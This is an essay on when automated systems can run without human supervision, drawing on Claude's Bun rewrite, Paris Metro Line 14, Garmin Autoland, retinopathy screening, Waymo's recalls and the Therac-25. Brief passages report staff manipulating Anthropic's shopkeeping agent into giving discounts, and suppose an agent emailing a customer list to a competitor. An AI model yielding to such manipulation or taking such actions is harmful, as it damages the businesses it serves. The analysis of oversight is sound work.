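Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests were equivalent to about twenty years of service. A radar's echoes mostly stay the same from one scan to the next, and each test represented an unusual event. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million of them take about nineteen years. Laboratory tests can therefore cover many years of rare events in a few months, as long as the inputs resemble those the system will receive in service and the testers have some way to recognise a correct output.

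The rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, came unusually close to meeting the second condition. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The old program served as a specification, because anyone unsure what the new version should do with some input could run the old one on it.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among 64 copies of Claude running in parallel. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and each change went through two reviews for faults before it entered the code. None of the translated code compiled yet, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that the Rust compiler reported. The compiler provided evidence that another model's opinion could not, because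 it applies the rules of the language regardless of any model's judgment.

By 19 July, Willison (2026) had found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and therefore on millions of devices, though Bun's developers had not yet put it in an ordinary numbered release. This is impressive evidence of what agents can do with a precise target, but weaker evidence that they could have worked unsupervised, since Sumner set up the process and changed it when it ran too slowly. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. A translation that matches the old program will also reproduce any mistakes in it.

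In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, a job for which it had no old program to copy. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into giving discounts. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, had gone much better commercially, although people could still persuade the agents to make bad decisions.

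Profit is easy to measure, but it is a poor specification for a shopkeeper. A shop can raise its profit for a month by overcharging regular customers or selling them faulty goods. An experimenter could write tests for those cases and for discounts, but customers would keep making requests that the tests did not cover. Running the shop revealed some of these requests, and the losses were small enough for Anthropic to accept in order to learn about them. A hospital or a bank would need to limit what an agent could do before letting it learn this way.

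## Trains, aircraft and medical devices that work without an operator

Before letting a machine run unsupervised, engineers have long limited what it can do. The best argument against requiring supervision comes from systems built this way, including a metro line, an emergency landing system for small aircraft and a test for eye disease. None of them has a complete specification, and their decisions can lead to death or loss of sight.

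### Paris Metro Line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers. Its software controls how fast each train runs, when it brakes and how close it may come to the train ahead.

On an earlier project, the operator, RATP, had learned to distrust testing. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) recounts that a train control system called SACEM had already passed validation in the late 1980s when track trials revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then worked through proofs by hand and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. RATP therefore required its supplier for Line 14 to use the B method for the software that prevents collisions. In this method, engineers prove a program correct while they build it.

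The engineers begin with an abstract model, which contains the relevant quantities and the operations that change them. It also contains an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. Suppose r is the position of the rear of the train ahead in metres, m is a safety margin and s is the point by which the following train must stop. The invariant is s ≤ r − m. At first, the engineers do not specify how the software will choose s, only that the choice must satisfy the invariant.

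They then refine the model by making it more definite. For example, they might divide the track into 100-metre blocks and always put s at the start of a block:

s = 100 × ⌊(r − m)/100⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. Rounding down can never make a number larger, so this rule always gives a value that the abstract model allows. Most steps are harder to prove. In general, let a be the state of the abstract model, c the state of the detailed one and J(a, c) the relation that links them. The engineers must prove that whenever J(a, c) holds and the detailed operation changes c to c′, the abstract operation can change a to some a′ for which J(a′, c′) holds. They repeat this until the model contains only instructions that a computer can translate directly into code. If every step is correct, the final program satisfies the first model.

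For Line 14, more than 110,000 lines of models became 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, reports that there were 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved most of them automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the other 8.1%, about 2,250 statements, which took 7.1 person-months, not counting the work of writing the models. The engineers proved only properties that bear on safety, so a proved program could still have had faults that delayed trains.

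Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, writes that the Line 14 software never needed modification after it entered service. CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, also praised the software's continuing safety in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). Neither source is independent, and an operator may leave a program unmodified because its remaining bugs are harmless. Still, 18 years without a correction is remarkable for a program of this size.

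The years of service alone would not justify much confidence. If, for illustration, 20 trains ran 18 hours a day over those 18 years, they accumulated about 2.4 million hours. With no dangerous failure in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.3 failures per million hours, more than a thousand times the airliner target of one per billion. The case for believing that the software is safer than this depends on the proof.

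The proof relies on things outside the software. If the equipment reports that the train ahead is 50 metres further on than it is, s will satisfy the invariant but still be wrong. One of Line 14's safety requirements was that the computed positions of the trains match their real ones, which nobody can establish from the program alone. Bonvoisin considered safety-critical software almost mastered by 2016, but thought whole railway systems were far from mastered. RATP was still trying to develop a proof that would cover the equipment, the operating rules and the data describing each line.

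People also watch Line 14 from a control room, where they can talk to passengers, stop trains and deal with breakdowns, so the line as a whole is not strictly unsupervised. But the software works alone on decisions such as when to brake, because people could hardly notice that a train was braking two seconds too late and correct it in time.

### Automatic landing

Airliners have landed automatically for decades while pilots monitored them. An ordinary autoland system follows radio signals from equipment at the runway and controls the aircraft until it touches down. The crew decide whether to use it, and under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS-AWO Issue 2*, they must be able to disengage it at any time.

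A good landing is much easier to specify than good driving. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the aircraft must touch down between 60 and 823 metres from the start of the runway, with its outer wheels no more than 21 metres from the centre line. The chance of breaching each limit should be about one in a million per landing, averaged over the expected conditions. It may rise to about one in 100,000 when one condition, such as the wind, is at its worst. The chance of tilting so far that a wing tip or engine hits the ground first should be lower, at one in 10 million on average.

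Manufacturers demonstrate this by simulating landings with varying wind, weight and equipment errors, rather than by making millions of test landings. They typically make about 100 real landings to check the simulation. By the rule of three, 100 landings without a failure would show only that fewer than 3% go wrong. The simulation can support a stronger claim because an aircraft responds fairly smoothly to a little more wind or weight, much as Parnas's beam responds to load. The simulation gives less protection against a bug that appears only at one particular value.

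These systems show that software can land an aircraft very accurately, but not that it can operate without a crew. Emergency autoland comes closer to showing that. Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, designed its system for flights where the only pilot collapses. According to the *Emergency Autoland Overview* from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a pilot or passenger can start the system with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot fails to respond to a check after it detects erratic flying or makes an emergency descent.

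The system broadcasts a distress call and waits 25 seconds so that air traffic controllers can clear the way. It chooses an airport based on weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower, then flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. According to Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, the system also shuts down the engines, and a pilot who recovers can take back control at any point.

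The FAA also lists the system's limits. It does not look for other aircraft, follow instructions from controllers or check whether a runway is closed, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses its GPS signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. These specification gaps are serious, but the designers know about them, and controllers can compensate for some of them by moving other aircraft away and clearing the runway.

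The system can be useful despite these gaps. If the only pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, almost everyone aboard will die without it. A system that landed safely nine times in ten would save most of them, although no airline would accept that rate for ordinary flights. The designers mainly have to prevent it from taking over from a healthy pilot, so it checks whether the pilot responds and lets the pilot switch it off.

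Garmin's Autoland system received its first approval, for the Piper M600, in May 2020. Flying Magazine's *Piper and Garmin Certify Autoland on Halo M600SLS* (2020) reports that the final flight tests included coordination with air traffic control. In a later European test, a Daher TBM 940 landed, stopped and shut down without pilot intervention.

The first confirmed use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator's account, quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, both pilots put on oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically. The system flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself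 safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that nobody went to hospital.

The aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but the operator says both pilots were conscious. They left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They watched it and were ready to take over, so the landing is not evidence of how the system performs when no one aboard can take over. The false announcement came from a small gap in the specification, since the standard messages Franklin lists include no other reason for an emergency landing.

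By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one known real activation. It succeeded, and the formula for a company's record therefore gives a two-in-three chance that the next one will too. Any greater confidence has to come from the flight tests and the long history of ordinary autoland.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

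Line 14 relies on proof and the landing systems on well-understood physics, but neither helps much with a neural network that interprets photographs. Even so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed one such system, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), to work without a specialist since 2018. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness.

A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, and no doctor has to look at the photographs first. The software looks for only one disease, above one level of severity, and does not choose a treatment.

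The specification for an autonomous AI system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy came from the scales specialists already used to grade the disease. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. They compared the software's results with gradings by a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. The trial had a written standard before anyone saw the results, although doctors can disagree about where mild disease ends.

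Abràmoff and Lavin report that the software detected 87.2% of the cases of more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without it (its specificity). The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below its target. The software could grade the images of 96.1% of patients.

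When the photographs are too poor to grade, the software reports this instead of giving a result. Staff can retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient to a specialist if the new photographs are still too poor. This is the test's safe state, but it protects only patients who go to the specialist appointment.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and 100 of them have the disease. If ungradable images are equally common in both groups, the software fails to grade the images of about 39 people. Of the rest, it correctly refers 84, needlessly refers 80 and misses 12. About 1.5% of the people it clears have the disease. Those 12 would normally wait a year for another test, a tolerable delay for most because retinopathy usually develops slowly. The comparison with a specialist's examination is also incomplete, because many people with diabetes never have one.

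Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* lists three such systems with FDA clearance, so the first was not an exception. Their performance in daily use is harder to judge than a train's. A collision is obvious, but a clinic may never learn that it cleared a patient by mistake, because it does not send cleared patients' photographs to a reading centre.

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic can renew some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor's approval. The trial excludes controlled drugs. Doctors review an initial batch of renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class alone, and the software is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. A pharmacist still dispenses the medicine.

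The initial review can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors checked 250 renewals in a class and found nothing wrong, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. The doctors also see only what the patient has told the software, so they may miss a symptom that should have stopped the renewal. A better test would compare these patients' later health with that of similar patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions.

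### What a general-purpose agent lacks

These systems show that a machine does not always need a human supervisor, even if nobody has completely specified and verified it. But engineers removed the operator from these tasks because they were unusually suitable, and regulators would have refused many others. The systems' success is therefore little evidence of how a less suitable task would turn out.

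The table compares them with a general-purpose agent that a company allows to use its computers.

| System | Operating domain | Permitted actions | What happens when it cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | One enclosed railway | Move, brake, open and close doors | The train stops |
| Emergency autoland | Approved aircraft within reach of a suitable airport | Choose an airport, fly there, broadcast and land | The aircraft flies on and keeps searching |
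| Retinopathy screening | Photographs of diabetic patients' eyes | Refer or clear | Staff refer the patient |
| General-purpose agent | Anything its tools can reach | Almost any sequence of computer operations | The agent stops, but its earlier actions remain |

The agent most clearly lacks a bounded operating domain. A train's sensors supply a fixed set of measurements, and the retinas and weather that other systems measure involve no deliberate deception. An agent that reads email can receive any text that anyone sends, including text written to mislead it. Staff exploited this when they tricked Anthropic's shopkeeping agent into giving discounts.

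A company can give an agent a short list of permitted actions, but this may not limit it much. With ten possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, and a harmful one may contain no step that looks harmful. Reading a customer list and sending an email are both ordinary work, but an agent could email the list to a competitor. A train's controls also allow a huge number of sequences, but these are easier to make safe because the train can only move along its track, and the same check on speed and distance applies after any sequence.

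Emergency autoland doesn't have a very good safe state, since an aircraft that flies straight on while it searches for an airport will eventually run out of fuel. Its designers can accept this because the people aboard were already in mortal danger. A company whose agent is about to pay its staff is in no such danger and can use its old procedure, so it has less reason to accept an agent that might stop halfway through, with some employees paid twice and others not at all. Databases can often undo an unfinished change automatically, but nobody can automatically undo a payment that another bank has accepted or a letter that a customer has read.

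Another advantage of Line 14 is that its software stayed the same, so each year of safe running added to the evidence about a single program, whereas developers replace the models behind agents every few months.

### Widening the domain step by step

Supporters of unsupervised AI can reply that nobody has to begin with a general-purpose agent. RATP first ran driverless trains on a new line and later converted Line 1, which had opened in 1900. Garmin's system began on one single-engine aircraft model. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that by October 2026 it was available on more than 15 models, including twin-engine jets, which were added that year. An agent could likewise start with one kind of invoice and take on another once it had a good record with the first.

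EASA's rules for ordinary autoland let manufacturers use simulation to extend their test results to higher airports, rather than starting again each time. A manufacturer that wants approval for airports at 8,000 feet can make its test landings at 5,000 feet and use simulation for the rest. For approval at 10,000 feet, it must make test landings at 9,000 feet. At 11,000 feet and above, EASA gives no credit for simulation, so the aircraft has to make real landings at that height.

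This works because altitude can be measured and engineers understand how thinner air affects a landing. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much a new task differs from the tasks an agent already does well. The time a task takes a person is one candidate, but Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest it is a poor guide to how hard short tasks are for AI. Two invoices that look alike to an accountant may also differ in a way that affects the model's performance.

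Without such a measure, the company has to test each kind of task separately. To show that an agent is 99.9% reliable on each of 1,000 kinds of task, it would need 3,000 attempts at each without a failure, or 3 million altogether. Many copies of the agent could make the attempts quickly, but if a person took one minute to check each result, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. The company might have to repeat much of this with the next model. Automatic checks would greatly reduce the work for tasks with exact answers.

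The agent must also recognise when a task is not of a kind it has passed tests on. The retinopathy software can reject a blurred photograph because its designers know what a usable one looks like. An agent needs a similar check for unfamiliar requests, and Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that its stated confidence is not yet a good check for open-ended work.

A company can reduce its dependence on that judgement by widening the agent's permissions in stages, as well as its tasks. It might first let the agent read invoices and draft payments, then pay existing suppliers, and later add new ones. At each stage, the company can work out the most it could lose, provided it limits the total amount the agent can pay. With only a limit of $50 on each payment, an agent could still lose $500,000 by making the same mistake 10,000 times.

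## Robotaxis on public roads

City streets are much less predictable than an enclosed railway or a photograph of a retina. Roadworks appear overnight, and police officers wave drivers through red lights. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis on such streets in more than ten American cities. It had 4,488 cars by November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and they made more than half a million trips a week. This is the largest current test of unsupervised operation in an open environment.

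Waymo's cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers do. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed construction zones, sometimes after Waymo had issued a repair.

### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

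| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are based on the numbers of Waymo crashes (about 183, 80 and 3) and treat the human benchmark as exact. The last interval is wide because there were only three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and some reports arrive after Waymo publishes its figures. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

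Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts, but the difference was much larger for some kinds of crash than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a predicted 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. Rear-end crashes were only about half the predicted number, at 88 compared with 169.

The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo's researchers then give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely from place to place. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles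 on average, so dividing crashes by the total miles driven would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

Finally, the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The lower figure is well outside the table's confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for a mistaken assumption. The adjustment doesn't affect the other two rows.

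The comparison is also with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day either. Some of Waymo's advantage comes from driving between trips with nobody inside to injure. But this can't explain most of it, because a Waymo's own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and they deployed 95% less often than expected from the benchmark.

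Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 7.1 million miles, and in 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checked the pattern without mileage figures by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. Intersection crashes made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' total, as expected if they fell by more than crashes in general. This comparison of crash types cannot show whether the total fell.

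Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims, which people make when they hold a driver responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the larger of their two studies, which covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's use of newer vehicles explains little of the difference.

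Waymo took part in all of these rate comparisons, and three of the first insurance study's six authors also wrote Waymo's crash papers. But the company must report its crashes to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and publishes enough data for others to repeat the calculation. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analyzed the federal data itself and also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. It would take several serious errors in the same direction to eliminate reductions this large.

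Waymo's figures do not yet support a claim about deaths, as the company acknowledged when it had 170.7 million miles. It has since almost reached the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together, so its three serious crashes may include fatal ones, which would raise the required distance. Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software. To decide whether a new version is ready, it relies on a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) rather than on these totals.

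### Errors that returned after repairs

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a child was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district recorded at least five violations after Waymo had told it of a fix. In December Waymo issued a formal recall of 3,067 cars, which was a software update and took no cars off the road.

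On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced that it was examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Eight months without a citation suggests that a later change helped, but schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

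The next recall concerned flooded roads. In April 2026 a Waymo with no passengers drove into one in San Antonio. The recall covered 3,791 cars whose software could slow down for standing water on a faster road but then drive into it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Waymo installed an interim update and put tighter limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a full repair. In May it paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because cars were entering flooded streets.

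Waymo began offering freeway trips in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed ramps and drove into construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but in May another seven cars passed between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco. Waymo then paused freeway service and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars might enter these zones because the software fails to recognise them or gives too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

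Freeway service resumed that summer, as Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day in San Francisco, a Waymo pulled onto the shoulder of another freeway and tried to pass police who were driving in front of traffic to slow it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had recurred after Waymo took corrective action. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in every other market.

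On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymos had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo said that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. On 6 November, before the last three incidents, it had already tightened the limits on where the cars could drive, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. At the end of November Rivers reported that Waymo still had no lasting repair.

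The second recall followed a crash in May. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer at an intersection signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the traffic in front had cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been out of sight. Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep obeying a signal once it could no longer detect the person giving it. The company finished installing a fix on 6 November.

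### Why both records can be true

An average crash rate mostly reflects situations that each car encounters many times a day, such as turning across traffic or noticing a cyclist, and Waymo's software handles these better than people do. Closed freeway lanes are rare, and Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. Even on surface streets, driving past a school bus affects the crash rate only if the car hits something.

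Including the freeway errors might not change the average much. Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in its four oldest markets in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every 2 million miles. If one in a hundred such incidents killed or seriously injured somebody, they would add about 0.005 serious crashes per million miles and lower Waymo's reduction in such crashes from 95% to about 92%. Waymo would still be much safer than the average driver, but construction workers would face a new danger that they could reasonably refuse to accept.

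Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is the right figure. Even if each incident had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 11 caused one. This calculation assumes the incidents were independent, which is doubtful because three cars drove into the same closure on 5 November. The lack of injuries so far is therefore weak evidence that driving into closed lanes is safe.

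Averages also hide how errors cluster. Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of blocking an intersection each day. About four of them will do so on a typical day. Now suppose 4,000 robotaxis share a flaw that makes all of them block intersections on one day in 1,000. The average is still four a day, but the city will go long periods without trouble and then have 4,000 stranded cars at once.

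Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's software is meant to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many of the cars stopped and stayed where they were. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day. People had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and another held up firefighters on their way to the substation, but a count of crashes would include none of these incidents.

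Stopping is often a reasonable safe state for a single car, but dozens of cars stopping at the same time can block roads that emergency services need. When one event makes many cars with the same software stop, the result is a common-cause failure. Fleet designers therefore need to check that the safe state is still safe when many cars enter it together.

### Repairing rare cases one at a time

Shared software also lets Waymo install a repair in every car within days, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. If each repair worked, Waymo would find rare problems quickly with a large fleet and remove them for good. The school bus and freeway incidents show that a repair can fail, and that Waymo may not discover the failure for months.

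A repair for a rare error is hard to test. Suppose an error happens once every 2 million miles and engineers want to show, with 95% confidence, that they have made it ten times rarer. By the rule of three, they need 60 million miles without a recurrence, which is four months of driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026. They can get an answer sooner by staging closures on a test track or in simulation, but only if they know which features of a closure cause the error.

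Several of the errors are also alike in that the software responded to a hazard at first and then stopped treating it as a reason to wait. NHTSA described cars that passed school buses after first slowing or stopping. The flood recall concerned cars that slowed for water and then drove into it, and the car in the police incident stopped for the officer before it drove on. Outsiders can't tell whether these errors have a common cause. If they do, adding a separate rule for each hazard wouldn't remove that cause, and it would lead to similar errors with other hazards.

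Even perfect repairs may lower the error rate slowly if there are many kinds of rare error. Suppose the software handles 1,000 kinds of situation badly, and the fleet meets each kind once in a billion miles on average. At 180 million miles a year, it would meet about 165 of them in the first year. If Waymo repaired each one perfectly after its first appearance, the rate of such errors would fall by only about a sixth. Littlewood and Strigini described the same diminishing returns in debugging.

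Narrowing the operating domain works faster, and Waymo has used it as a temporary remedy for both floods and construction zones. But it works only if the car can reliably tell where the domain ends. A ban on freeways is easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes, because freeways are on the map, while lanes open and close every night. To avoid closed lanes, the software must either receive an accurate list of closures or recognise them itself, which it had failed to do. The limits Waymo set on 6 November did not keep its cars out of closed lanes three days later. Removing freeways from the domain solved the problem but made the service less useful.

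These failures support premise 3 of the argument for supervision, that a large system will sometimes act wrongly on occasions nobody can list beforehand. They do not show that the cars should have drivers, because that depends on whether the errors a driver would prevent outweigh the errors a driver would cause. Drivers do not always intervene in time. In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian with a driver at the wheel.

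### What the remote staff do

Waymo employs people, some of them in the Philippines, who help its cars remotely. According to Waymo, a car contacts them when it needs more information about a confusing or unusual situation. For example, a worker might look at the camera images and tell the car whether a road is closed. During these exchanges, the software normally still does the driving, including braking and steering.

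Waymo's service is unsupervised under the earlier definition, which doesn't count help on request as supervision, but it still depends on people. Remote staff help least with the errors that led to the freeway ban, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it.

Remote staff can also cause errors. In January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and sent a request to remote staff. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present, and the car drove past the bus. The software had behaved correctly until the agent intervened. This is an example of the harm that people cause by intervening wrongly, which is s in the first section's formula.

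The San Francisco blackout also exposed a staffing limit, because too many cars requested help at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with the company. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each of which needs two minutes of help every five hours. That is 200 requests an hour, enough to keep about seven people busy. If a blackout makes every car request help once every ten minutes, the company needs 200 people. Keeping that many on standby for a rare emergency would use up much of the money saved by removing drivers.

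People outside Waymo therefore do some of the work of dealing with its cars. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it contacts its support staff. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told Fast Company that hold-ups take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. A full comparison with human drivers would include this time, as well as the injuries the cars prevent.

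While California's ban lasts, Waymo is testing on freeways elsewhere with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is supervision in the strict sense, and the company is using it to collect evidence that it can later do without supervision. The specialists' interventions could help show how much a supervisor adds, if Waymo recorded how often they prevented a crash and how often they were unnecessary.

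### A rival's crash record

Waymo's results do not apply to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo with Cruise, a General Motors company then running driverless taxis in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had driven about 1 million miles there without a driver, and Cruise's about 750,000. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hail drivers, but Cruise had significantly more.

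A comparison over so few miles can be informative because most of these crashes were minor. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor crashes are much more frequent than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. But a company could have many minor crashes and few serious ones, so the comparison does not show which company's cars were more likely to injure somebody.

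Chen and Shladover also included test cars with a supervisor at the wheel. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than these, while Cruise's crashed more often. This shows that the choice of system can matter more than the presence of a supervisor, so a regulator deciding whether to license a new operator needs that operator's own record, which the regulator will not have at first. The comparison does not show whether the supervisors helped, because the test cars came from several companies, and companies use test cars to try out software that they don't yet trust.

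## What accident investigations show

Waymo's record shows how often its cars crash, but outsiders can't tell whether the errors that returned after repairs had a common cause. Accident investigations can establish in detail why one system failed, but not how often similar systems fail.

Four questions help to compare such failures. Did the program break its specification? Was the specification wrong, or did it not cover the situation? Had people relied on an assumption about the program's environment that was no longer true? Could a person have intervened in time? The last question tests premise 5 of the argument for supervision, that a person would stop enough wrong actions to make supervision worthwhile.

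### Old software in new machines

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died as a result. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no official body investigated the accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits and government files.

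The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed the letter to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a change that the operator finished during that time. The turntable therefore moved to the position for electrons while other parts of the machine kept their X-ray settings. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later.

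The operator saw the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested the dose had been too low. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, and it fired again. She could neither see nor hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. After a second patient received a fatal overdose three weeks later, she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out how to reproduce the error. It appeared only when she edited quickly, which is why AECL's engineers had not managed to trigger it.

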